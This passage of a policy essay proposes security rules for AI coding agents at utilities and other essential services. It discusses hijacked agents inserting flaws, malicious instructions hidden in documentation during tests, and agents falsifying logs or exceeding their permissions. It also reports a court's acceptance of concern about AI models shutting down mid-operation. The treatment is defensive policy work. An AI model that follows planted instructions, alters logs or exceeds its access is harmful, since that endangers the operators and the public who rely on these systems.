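Overlap between models matters at least as much. Suppose four competing agents all run on one model, which has a 0.5% yearly chance of a fault that affects everyone, and each agent adds a 0.5% risk of its own. The chance of losing all 100 firms is then about 0.5%. That is half the chance with a single supplier, but 500,000 times what a regulator would calculate by treating the four agents as independent. Even if the shared model accounted for only a tenth of the risk, the chance would be about one in a thousand.

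The numbers are invented, and two of the assumptions probably make sharing an agent look worse than it is. First, a compromised agent harms some users more than others. If 30 of the 100 firms confine their agents well enough to stop the attack, 70 firms are harmed in the worst year. Similarly, the SolarWinds attackers broke into only a tiny share of the organisations they had exposed. Second, a large provider can afford better security than 100 small ones. If better security cut the shared agent's risk to 0.2%, the firms would suffer a fifth as many compromises on average. A rule that pushed them towards weaker products could then do more harm than good.

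Whether a country should accept more security compromises on average to avoid one enormous one depends on who the users are. If the 100 firms sell unrelated things to different people, losing them together may be little worse than losing them one at a time. Losing 100 hospitals together is far worse, because a hospital that loses its records system can send ambulances to a nearby hospital only if that one's system still works. The victims would also compete for the few people who know how to clean up after an attack. Hospitals or banks depending on the same few providers is therefore a much better reason for special rules than a high market share overall.

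### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

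The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

This was a weak test of dependence, even though one decision cut off every user of a leading model without notice. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) dates the models' launch to only three weeks before their return, so most customers had used them for a few days at most before losing access and could hardly have built much around them. Anthropic's other models also kept working, so customers could go back to the ones they had used the week before without changing provider. It remains unclear how many switched to a rival instead, and how much the interruption harmed customers.

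The withdrawal shows how fast access can disappear. A contract requiring 90 days' notice before any model change would not have helped, because the provider had no notice either. Staying on a fixed version would not have helped if the government had chosen that version to withdraw. A company whose agent restarts failed servers at night would need a fallback that works the same evening.

### The Pentagon replaces Claude

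The Pentagon had used Claude for much longer. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic met the department's requirements for classified networks in late 2024, before any other AI company, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them.

The Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down over contract terms. Anthropic barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. After Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk" on 3 March. That label lets the government exclude a supplier, so it does nearly the opposite of critical-infrastructure designation. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180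 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

In February, an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses, as Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) quoted Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, describing a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they might depend on one software provider with no alternative.

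Installing another model was easy, but replacing what had been built around Claude took longer. A source close to Palantir, the defence contractor that hosted Claude on the classified networks, told Scientific American that swapping models was simple, and OpenAI announced its own classified deal within hours of the blacklisting. But staff had to disconnect each integration separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews. According to Fine Day Radio, Palantir had used Claude Code to build prompts and workflows for Maven, its intelligence and targeting system, and had to rebuild parts of the software. The same report said that developers lost custom agents built to process large amounts of data, one official's colleagues went back to querying data by hand in Excel, and some users stalled in the hope that the dispute would end.

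Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, predicted that certifying replacements could take 12 to 18 months. Three months after the order, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). But on 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven's move had finished months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that cites the BBC. It missed its original end-of-August target because Claude was embedded in several systems.

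The switch took about seven months, slower than officials had planned but much faster than Saunders had feared. How much it disrupted work is harder to judge, because nearly everyone who has described it has an interest. Michael said the transition had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, the company's technology chief, said the switch had no operational impact, but Palantir has an interest in reassuring its customer. The anonymous users who complained in March were losing a tool they liked. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home matched four hours on government systems, but blamed the government's platform, which did not allow staff to build agents, rather than the models that had replaced Claude.

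An ordinary company could probably switch faster than the Pentagon, since it doesn't have to get each model approved for classified networks. But an agent that releases code would be harder to replace than the Pentagon's Claude because it would have more connections. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude on those networks more like a chatbot than an agent acting on its own. The Pentagon relied heavily on Claude, but it also had time to phase it out. It required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Customers who suddenly lost Fable 5 had barely started using it, so neither case shows what would happen if an established coding agent disappeared overnight.

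### Where the court case stands

Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against it for its views on AI safety. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record "slim". Lin blocked both the government-wide ban and the order that stopped military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

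On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a 2018 procurement security law by two votes to one, so the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude stands for now. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. On 13 October it asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

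The government caused both interruptions. Critical-infrastructure status helps companies defend themselves against hackers and foreign states, but it would probably not have stopped the Commerce Department or the Pentagon. A buyer worried about losing its agent therefore has to plan for political decisions as well as technical failures.

### What makes switching easy or hard

Regulators care about substitutability, meaning how quickly and cheaply a user can replace a supplier. Coding agents seem easy to replace, because several companies sell close substitutes and the lead changes often. Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon's mistake had been relying on one model in an industry where the front-runner might change every month. Falling prices make it cheaper to keep a second agent ready. Models with downloadable weights offer extra protection, since no provider can switch off a customer's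 own copy.

If the online shop's agent vanished, buying another might take an afternoon. If the old agent reached the project tracker and the database through the open Model Context Protocol, a new one that supports the protocol could use the same connections, but connections built for one product would need rewriting. The shop would then have to decide again which repositories the agent can read, which commands it can run and which actions need approval. In a rush, it might give the new agent full access, which could leave the shop less secure than before.

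The shop could also lose any notes its agent had built up over a year, such as why a strange piece of code exists or which test fails for no good reason. The next agent can read those notes if they are stored in ordinary files in the repository, but they may disappear with the provider's account if they are stored there.

Staff habits are harder to change. People who work with a model for months learn where it goes wrong. Kahn worries that after a switch they will keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. This risk should fade as they gain experience, but it is highest when the shop is also reconnecting everything else.

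Loss of skill is more serious because changing suppliers doesn't restore it. A team that has let its experienced engineers go needs an agent, even if any of several would do. Competition protects that team when one provider fails, but not when a fault in a shared model disables several products at once.

### When the code itself is suspect

Switching providers restores a service that has stopped, but it does not repair code the old agent has corrupted. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about restrictions on use, not sabotaged code, so the Pentagon's experience is evidence only about replacing a service.

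Suppose a bank learns that attackers have controlled its coding agent for 90 days. It can switch to a rival agent that afternoon, which stops the old one from adding flaws. But if the old agent made 50 changes a day, the bank has 4,500 changes to check. At half an hour each, that is 2,250 hours, more than a year's work for one engineer. The bank can check the most important systems first, such as payments, but it can't restore the version from 90 days ago without also losing three months of legitimate work and security fixes. If a hundred firms used the same agent, they would all need reviewers in the same week.

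The bank might ask another agent to do the checking, which could save a lot of time if that agent is good at finding flaws. But if it runs on the same model as the first agent, it may miss the same mistakes or follow the same hidden instructions.

A bank that keeps two agents in service is much less likely to be left without one, but more likely to have one compromised. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of being unavailable on a given day, the chance that both are down is only 0.01%. But if each also has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, and both can change the payment system, the chance that at least one is compromised nearly doubles, to 1.99%. The bank can avoid most of that extra risk by keeping the second agent's access switched off until it is needed, although it would then have to test occasionally that the spare still works.

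## What stricter rules would require beyond a purchase contract

Under a purchase contract, the buyer and the provider decide for themselves whether to keep a spare agent or check three months of old changes after a breach. Stricter rules would turn some of these decisions into duties that an outsider can check and enforce. American electricity and pipeline companies already work under such rules, so there is some evidence about what they cost and where they fail.

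### How the electricity standards treat suppliers

Most US critical-infrastructure sectors rely on voluntary cooperation, but the high-voltage grid has had mandatory cybersecurity standards for more than fifteen years. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC and its regional partners audit utilities and can fine them more than $1 million a day for a serious violation. In 2019, one utility agreed to pay $10 million over 127 violations.

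The standards, known as CIP for "critical infrastructure protection", make each utility sort its grid systems into high, medium and low impact. The standard on suppliers, CIP-013, applies to the high and medium groups. A utility must have a plan for assessing the risks of buying from a supplier or switching to another. Its purchasing process must cover six matters:

- notice of security incidents at the supplier
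- joint responses to those incidents
- notice when a supplier's employee should lose access
- disclosure of known vulnerabilities
- checks that software is genuine and unaltered
- controls on the supplier's remote access.

The *Supply Chain Cyber Security Risk Management Plan* (2024) of LADWP, the city-owned utility in Los Angeles, has one process for assessing vendors, another for monitoring them afterwards, and a questionnaire. A senior manager has to approve the plan at least every 15 months, and it had reached version 6.2 by February 2024.

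Most of this resembles ordinary procurement, except that the utility must do it and an auditor can ask for proof. Only the utility has this duty, because FERC's authority covers the users, owners and operators of the grid, not the companies that sell them software. CIP-013 also doesn't cover the actual contract terms or the supplier's compliance with them. A utility could still pass its audit if it asked a supplier for incident notices and the supplier refused.

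FERC's audits are thorough. Its staff request data, visit sites, interview employees and watch systems in operation, according to Industrial Defender's *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned*. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) reports that most of the security processes staff examined in 2025 met the requirements, though some risks remained. In an earlier round of audits, staff found that utilities generally had plans for assessing new suppliers, but some had not decided what to do about the risks they identified, LexBlog reported. This is evidence that the standard gets utilities to assess their suppliers, but much weaker evidence that it makes them safer.

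The SolarWinds attack shows the limits of one of the six matters, checking that software is genuine. When CIP-013 took effect in October 2020, the back door was already in Orion's updates. Those updates would have passed the check because SolarWinds had signed them itself. A signature shows who sent an update, but not whether attackers controlled the sender's build system. The same would be true of signatures on a coding agent's updates.

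### Pipeline rules after Colonial

In May 2021 criminals broke into the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. They got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Colonial shut down the pipeline because it feared the attack would spread, and petrol stations across the Southeast ran dry. Until then the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had given pipeline companies only voluntary guidelines on cyber security.

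TSA issued its first binding directive three weeks later. Operators of the most critical pipelines had to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours (later 24), name a coordinator available at all hours, and review their weaknesses. A second directive in July ordered specific technical measures. Operators complained that many of these suited office computers better than pipeline equipment, and a year later TSA rewrote the directive to require results rather than specific measures. Operators must keep their control systems separate enough to run the pipeline when the business network is compromised. They must also control access, watch for intrusions and repair vulnerabilities. Each operator writes its own plan to meet these requirements and must follow it once TSA approves it. Since 2023, operators have also had to assess all their measures over a three-year cycle and practise parts of their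 incident response every year.

Anyone writing rules for coding agents should start with TSA's rewritten version, because a rule that names a type of sandbox would become outdated as quickly as TSA's first list. A requirement that an agent be unable to release code to a control room by itself could last for years, and an inspector could test it by having the agent try.

In 2024 TSA proposed permanent rules for pipelines, railways and buses, which it estimated would cost about $2.1 billion over ten years. The main duties would fall on roughly 220 pipeline and rail operators, an average of a little under $1 million a year each, though a large pipeline company would pay far more than a small railway. The 70 or so bus operators would have only limited duties, such as reporting incidents. The benefit is harder to measure because successful attacks on pipelines were rare both before and after the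 directives. The directives did at least give TSA something to inspect and a reason to employ inspectors. GAO found that the agency's pipeline security branch had shrunk to a single full-time post in 2014.

### Nine duties and who would carry them

Rules for coding agents could borrow from both systems. In the table below, "sector regulator" means whoever already supervises the deployer. For a power utility, that is FERC and NERC.

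| Part | Who bears the duty | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage test | The deployer classifies each agent. The provider counts its essential customers. | Sector regulator | The regulator classifies the agent itself and fines a company that hid one |
| Register | The deployer, using version details from the provider | Sector regulator, by comparing a sample of entries with real permissions | An unlisted agent loses access until the deployer lists it |
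| Identity | The deployer issues it. The provider's product must support it. | Auditor, by tracing a sample of actions to their source | The deployer cancels shared credentials, even if work stops |
| Access limits | Deployer | Auditor, by trying forbidden actions | The regulator orders the access removed |
| Independent testing | The provider for the product, the deployer for its own settings | A tester whom the regulator assigns | No write access to essential systems until a retest succeeds |
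| Notice of changes | Provider | The deployer, by comparing notices with the versions it receives | A fine, and the right to return to the earlier version |
| Incident reports | Both | Sector regulator and CISA | A fine for late or missing reports |
| Logs | Both, with separate copies | Auditor | The deployer treats the missing period as a breach and reviews the work |
| Running without the agent | Deployer | The regulator watches an exercise | The deployer cuts back its use until an exercise succeeds |

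Regulators could impose the deployer's duties in the electricity sector largely through new standards under existing law. The provider's duties would need an act of Congress. Britain and the EU already place some security and incident-reporting duties directly on suppliers such as cloud providers, though they supervise suppliers most closely in finance.

Several of the penalties take away access instead of money. A very large company may hardly notice a fine, but removing an agent's permission limits the harm it can do that same day. Fines are still necessary to penalize concealment, since a regulator can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about.

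### Where to set the threshold

Training compute is a poor threshold because it ignores access, and the federal definition of critical software is too broad because it would cover most coding agents, even one that only maintains a florist's website. The electricity standards come closer because they look at consequences. They cover equipment whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. Including misuse helps because a hijacked agent may never stop working. But 15 minutes is much too short for a coding agent, whose bad change might sit in a repository for weeks before anyone installs it. The standards would therefore probably exclude an agent that wrote control-room software, even though they would cover the software itself.

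A better test would drop the time limit. It would cover any agent that can, without effective approval from someone else, change software that runs an essential service or use credentials that give access to it. It would also cover a read-only agent that can see such credentials or a list of unrepaired flaws in the service's systems. All other agents would stay under ordinary procurement.

People will argue most about the word "effective", because a company could escape the rules by having a tired engineer approve two hundred changes a day. An auditor could test whether the engineer's review is effective by adding harmless but faulty changes to the queue. If the engineer approves most of them, the approval shouldn't count.

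This test still applies to one deployer at a time, and FERC's latest audits show why that is not enough. Staff found a parent company and a shared contractor controlling several generating companies' plants from single control points. Each company had rated its own systems low impact, but together the systems met the criteria for medium impact, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's account of the audit report. NERC will monitor this aggregation of control as a security risk next year, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*.

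Coding agents could create the same problem on a larger scale. A control centre for generation normally becomes medium impact at 1,500 megawatts. Suppose ten companies with 200 megawatts each let one provider's agent change their control software. Each company is far below the limit, but the agent can affect 2,000 megawatts. The provider should have to add up its customers' capacity and take on duties of its own once the total passes the sector's existing limit. The total could be measured in beds for hospitals and in payments for banks. The limits would be somewhat arbitrary, as 1,500 megawatts is, but a company would at least know whether it had passed them.

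Regulators would also have to decide whether stricter rules apply to agents already in use. CIP-013 does not require utilities to renegotiate existing contracts. By contrast, an August 2026 executive order on foreign-produced grid equipment made no exception for equipment already installed, according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI*. The order's approach suits agents better because, unlike an electrical transformer, an agent can change substantially after purchase. One that a utility bought in 2025 has probably had several new models since.

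### A register that attackers would want

Regulators can't add up anything until someone records which agents are in use. New York started in September 2026, when its Public Service Commission ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, including each system's purpose and level of human oversight. The utilities also had to describe their testing, override and oversight practices in a second filing. One official called the inventory "step zero", according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*. The commission's chair expects reports twice a year, though the order doesn't require them.

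For coding agents, each entry should also list the model version, the plug-in tools, the repositories and live systems the agent can access, the actions that need approval, and the employee responsible for the agent. An entry that names no responsible employee is a warning sign. An industry commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech argues that every agent should have a human owner who approves what it may access.

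A national register with all this detail would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service because it would show which utilities had given the same agent the most power and where human approval was missing.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a system that could help, though they designed it mainly for agents that deal with strangers. Each agent would carry a pseudonymous identifier, like a car's number plate. A third-party registry could link the identifier to a responsible person or company, while a neutral party would hold the sensitive details and release them only through due process. The agent's profile would include an "agent bill of materials" listing its models, provider and evaluations.

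Keeping the dangerous details out of the central register would protect the twelve utilities better than pseudonyms, which would do little to hide such well-known companies. The regulator would hold only each deployer's provider, model family and coverage class, and each deployer would keep the list of repositories and permissions on its own systems. If a provider announced a breach, the regulator would ask every deployer of that product to check its list and answer within hours. This is slower than searching one database, and a few deployers would answer badly. It still seems the best choice, because the regulator needs the register mostly to see how many deployers depend on the same provider or model family, and that takes very little information about each company.

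### Giving each agent an identity

None of these checks works if a coding agent logs in as the developer who started it, because the records show only the developer's name. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a laboratory project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would cover how to identify an agent, authenticate that identity and authorise the agent's actions. It would also link the agent to the person it acts for and track where its prompts and data came from. One of the project's three suggested uses is developing and deploying software.

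Most of the standards are older than today's agents. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity, so nobody has to store a password in a file. OAuth issues a token, a digital pass that specifies what its holder may do. An agent at a power company could prove its identity with SPIFFE, receive an OAuth token to read one repository for an hour, and lose it when the task ended.

According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, however, early users often share their own passwords with agents, or give them long-lasting keys that sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds a key can use it. *Back to the Future* also warns that an agent running under a developer's local account can impersonate the developer, and that too many approval requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking.

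Two of the questions that Booth and colleagues put to the public are especially hard for coding agents. One is how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions a task will need. A workable answer is to give the agent almost no access at first and let it request more on a temporary basis, with routine requests decided by rule and the few dangerous ones by a person. The other is how to judge the sensitivity of data after an agent has combined it. Four hundred repositories might each be harmless to read but together show where a power company's defences are weakest. An agent should therefore need separate approval to see the full supply chain, even if the company has already approved access to each repository.

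The project is at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper, and a demonstration is still being planned. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cyber security centre (NCCoE), summarises the comments and invites more. The project will eventually produce a practice guide, which nobody has to follow unless a regulator adopts it. The first phase excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. Regulators needn't wait for the guide, since short-lived and narrowly limited tokens already exist and a rule could require them now.

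None of this stops an attack, because a hijacked agent still has a valid identity. It does make an attack much easier to investigate afterwards, provided that the logs survive. They should be kept on a separate system where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that a missing entry can be detected. The log should also separate what a person asked for from what the agent did, as two industry coalitions urged in comments to NIST, according to Kotz's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. In August FERC approved a new version of the standard on monitoring traffic inside utilities' protected networks, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*. Utilities will be able to compare an agent's log with this monitoring data, where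 an agent that falsified its own log would still leave traces.

### Testing a product that changes every week

The audits that Illinois will require of large developers won't show how an agent behaves in one utility's repositories. A useful test would put the agent in a copy of the deployer's set-up, hide malicious instructions in the documentation, offer it credentials that it shouldn't use, and record what it does. To keep the tester independent, the regulator could assign one from an approved pool and pay it from a fund that providers finance. The tester then wouldn't lose a client by reporting bad results.

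The harder problem is that the result may be out of date within days. If approval takes a month and the model changes weekly, the deployer is always about four versions behind, and the delay also holds back security fixes. At the other extreme, many utilities now let model changes through without review, perhaps without realising it. They review changes to a "baseline" for each important system, which lists such things as its operating system, installed software and patches. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a provider can replace the model behind an AI tool without altering any item on that list.

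FERC's auditors have begun to look at such tools. In October, FERC staff reported that products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot were increasingly common inside networks that the CIP standards cover. Utilities generally controlled these products but handled their access in different ways. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* suggests reopening a tool's approval after any of seven kinds of change, including a new service account, wider permissions, newly connected data, a new model version and the removal of a human approval point. The firm sells advice to utilities, so it has some interest in a long list, but each change could make a tool more dangerous without a new purchase.

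Treating all seven alike would bring back the monthly queue. A better rule would base the review on what the change lets the agent do. A new model with the same permissions could go through automated tests and then spend a week on unimportant repositories before it touches essential ones. A change that lets the agent reach, alter or release something new would need a full human review. Urgent security fixes could go in at once and be tested afterward. The provider would have to keep the previous version available for perhaps 90 days, so that the deployer has something to use if the new one fails a test.

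This won't catch a model that behaves well for a week and badly later. The permanent limits on access have to cover that risk.

### Reports, and a day without the agent

Utilities already have to report a serious cyber incident within one hour of identifying it, and a failed attempt on an important system by the end of the next day. In its summary of the 2023 audits, FERC reminded them that they must report attempts too. A rule for agents should also require reports of failed attempts, since a report of a near miss at one customer could alert all the others. It should also cover cases where an agent exceeds its permissions with no attacker involved.

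One incident at a utility can already require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, so another form would be unwelcome. Adding a few questions about agents to the existing forms, and letting agencies share the answers, would achieve more than a separate reporting system. The questions would cover which agent was involved, which version it was, and which systems it could reach.

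Providers should also be required to search for incidents, because a reporting deadline would not have helped in the weeks before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach. When one provider reports a new kind of incident, the others would have, say, two weeks to look for the same pattern in their own records and tell the regulator what they found.

The last duty is to be able to operate without the agent. Colonial stopped its pumps, which the attackers had not targeted, because it couldn't be sure of running safely with its business network compromised. Once a year, a deployer could switch off its coding agent without warning and ask the staff to write, check and release an urgent fix. The company would then learn, before a real outage, whether anyone on its staff can still do this.

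### A power utility adopts a coding agent

Suppose a utility wants to give one coding agent access to all 400 of its repositories, 30 of which hold software for its control centre. Either way, the utility would still have to authorise changes to the control centre's own systems, because the existing standards require this no matter who wrote the code.

With a purchase contract alone, the security team sends the provider a questionnaire, reads its audit report, and negotiates 72 hours' notice of any breach and 30 days' notice of a new model. Developers run the agent under their own accounts, and at first it only proposes changes. After four months without problems, a manager lets it merge its own changes to the public website, but the setting applies to all 400 repositories and nobody notices. The provider emails notice of a new model, as the contract requires, and a busy team files the email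 without acting on it.

In the autumn the provider discovers that attackers have controlled the agent for three weeks and tells the utility the next day. The utility's records show 100 changes on each of 15 working days, all under developers' names. The agent made about 40 of these a day, but nobody can tell which ones. Checking all 1,500 changes at half an hour each would take 750 hours.

Under the stricter rules, the utility has to classify the repositories before the agent starts. The 370 ordinary ones stay under normal purchasing practice. For the other 30, the agent gets a separate identity, no internet access and no permission to merge, and a tester spends a week trying to make it misbehave. The manager's change would trigger a review, because it lets the agent alter something it couldn't before. Someone would then probably limit it to the website.

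The attack could still happen under these rules, but engineers could tell from the logs that the agent made 600 of the 1,500 changes and that 45 of those touched control-centre code. They could check the 45 in about 23 hours and then check the rest. Meanwhile, the regulator would ask every other utility that uses the product to do the same.

| Stage | What the purchase contract gives | What the stricter regime adds |
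|---|---|---|
| Approval | Questionnaire answers, an audit report, a price and a cap on liability | Classification by consequence, a register entry, a separate identity and a test in the utility's own set-up |
| Model update | An email 30 days ahead | Automated tests, a trial on unimportant code, a return to the old version, and a full review if the agent's powers grow |
| After a breach | Notice within 72 hours and perhaps limited damages | Logs that identify the agent's work, a report that reaches other utilities, and an order to suspend access if necessary |
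| Exit | A notice period and deletion of the utility's data | A rehearsed way to work without the agent, cancelled credentials, and logs that the utility keeps |

A very good contract could include many items in the third column. For example, this utility could ask for separate identities and old versions, as a careful one would. But it could not use a contract to make the provider warn its competitors or to make other utilities check their code. Those two requirements are the strongest reason for a regime because they address harm that spreads between customers. The other requirements would mainly hold careless deployers to practices that careful ones already follow.

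The example also makes the rules look more effective than they would be if the attackers had used the agent only to read. The utility would then have nothing to reverse, but the attackers would have a copy of the control-centre code, and the engineers would have to assume that the attackers knew its flaws.

### Agents with no vendor

A utility can also download a free agent such as OpenClaw, pair it with a model whose weights are public, and run both on its own computers. Nobody then owes the utility a notice or an incident report. Placing those duties on the volunteers who wrote the agent would be unfair and mostly useless, since they could stop publishing it or might live in another country.

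It would be better if whoever puts the agent to work on an essential system also took on the provider's duties. The electricity standards already place the duty on the utility. The utility would then arrange the tests, record the changes and search for incidents. A company that packages the free software and sells support for it would take over those duties by contract and become a provider itself. Small utilities could pay jointly for one tested version, perhaps through a trade association, though any fault in that version would then affect all of them.

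One advantage of open agents is that the utility holds the model file, so it can verify the file's hash and control when the model changes. The weekly update is then no longer a problem. But the utility would have to notice for itself when a security fix came out, and small utilities often won't.

### Costs that favour large providers

Suppose that testing, logging and reporting cost a provider $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $5 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up with $10 million. If the start-up leaves the market, its customers will probably move to one of the leaders, which would increase the common-mode risk that justified the rules.

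The threshold removes much of this burden, because a start-up whose agents only propose changes for review would have no new duties. For covered products, regulators in electricity, health and finance should accept the same core test, so a provider pays for it once. Contributions to the testing fund could rise with the number of essential systems a provider's agents can reach. A provider's duties could also increase as its reach grows, starting with a few basic ones for its first essential customer and reaching the full set only when its combined reach passes the sector's limit.

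Deployers also differ in how much compliance work they can handle. Los Angeles's utility can maintain a long supplier plan and a questionnaire, while a rural cooperative may have one person managing all its computers. CIP-013 addresses this by exempting low-impact systems, which makes sense for a single small utility but less sense when two hundred of them use the same agent. The cooperative's best protection would be a product with safe default settings, and setting those defaults is the provider's responsibility.

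Large providers would still have some advantage. A regulator should publish how many independent providers and separate underlying models serve each essential industry, and treat a fall in either number as a drawback of its rules.
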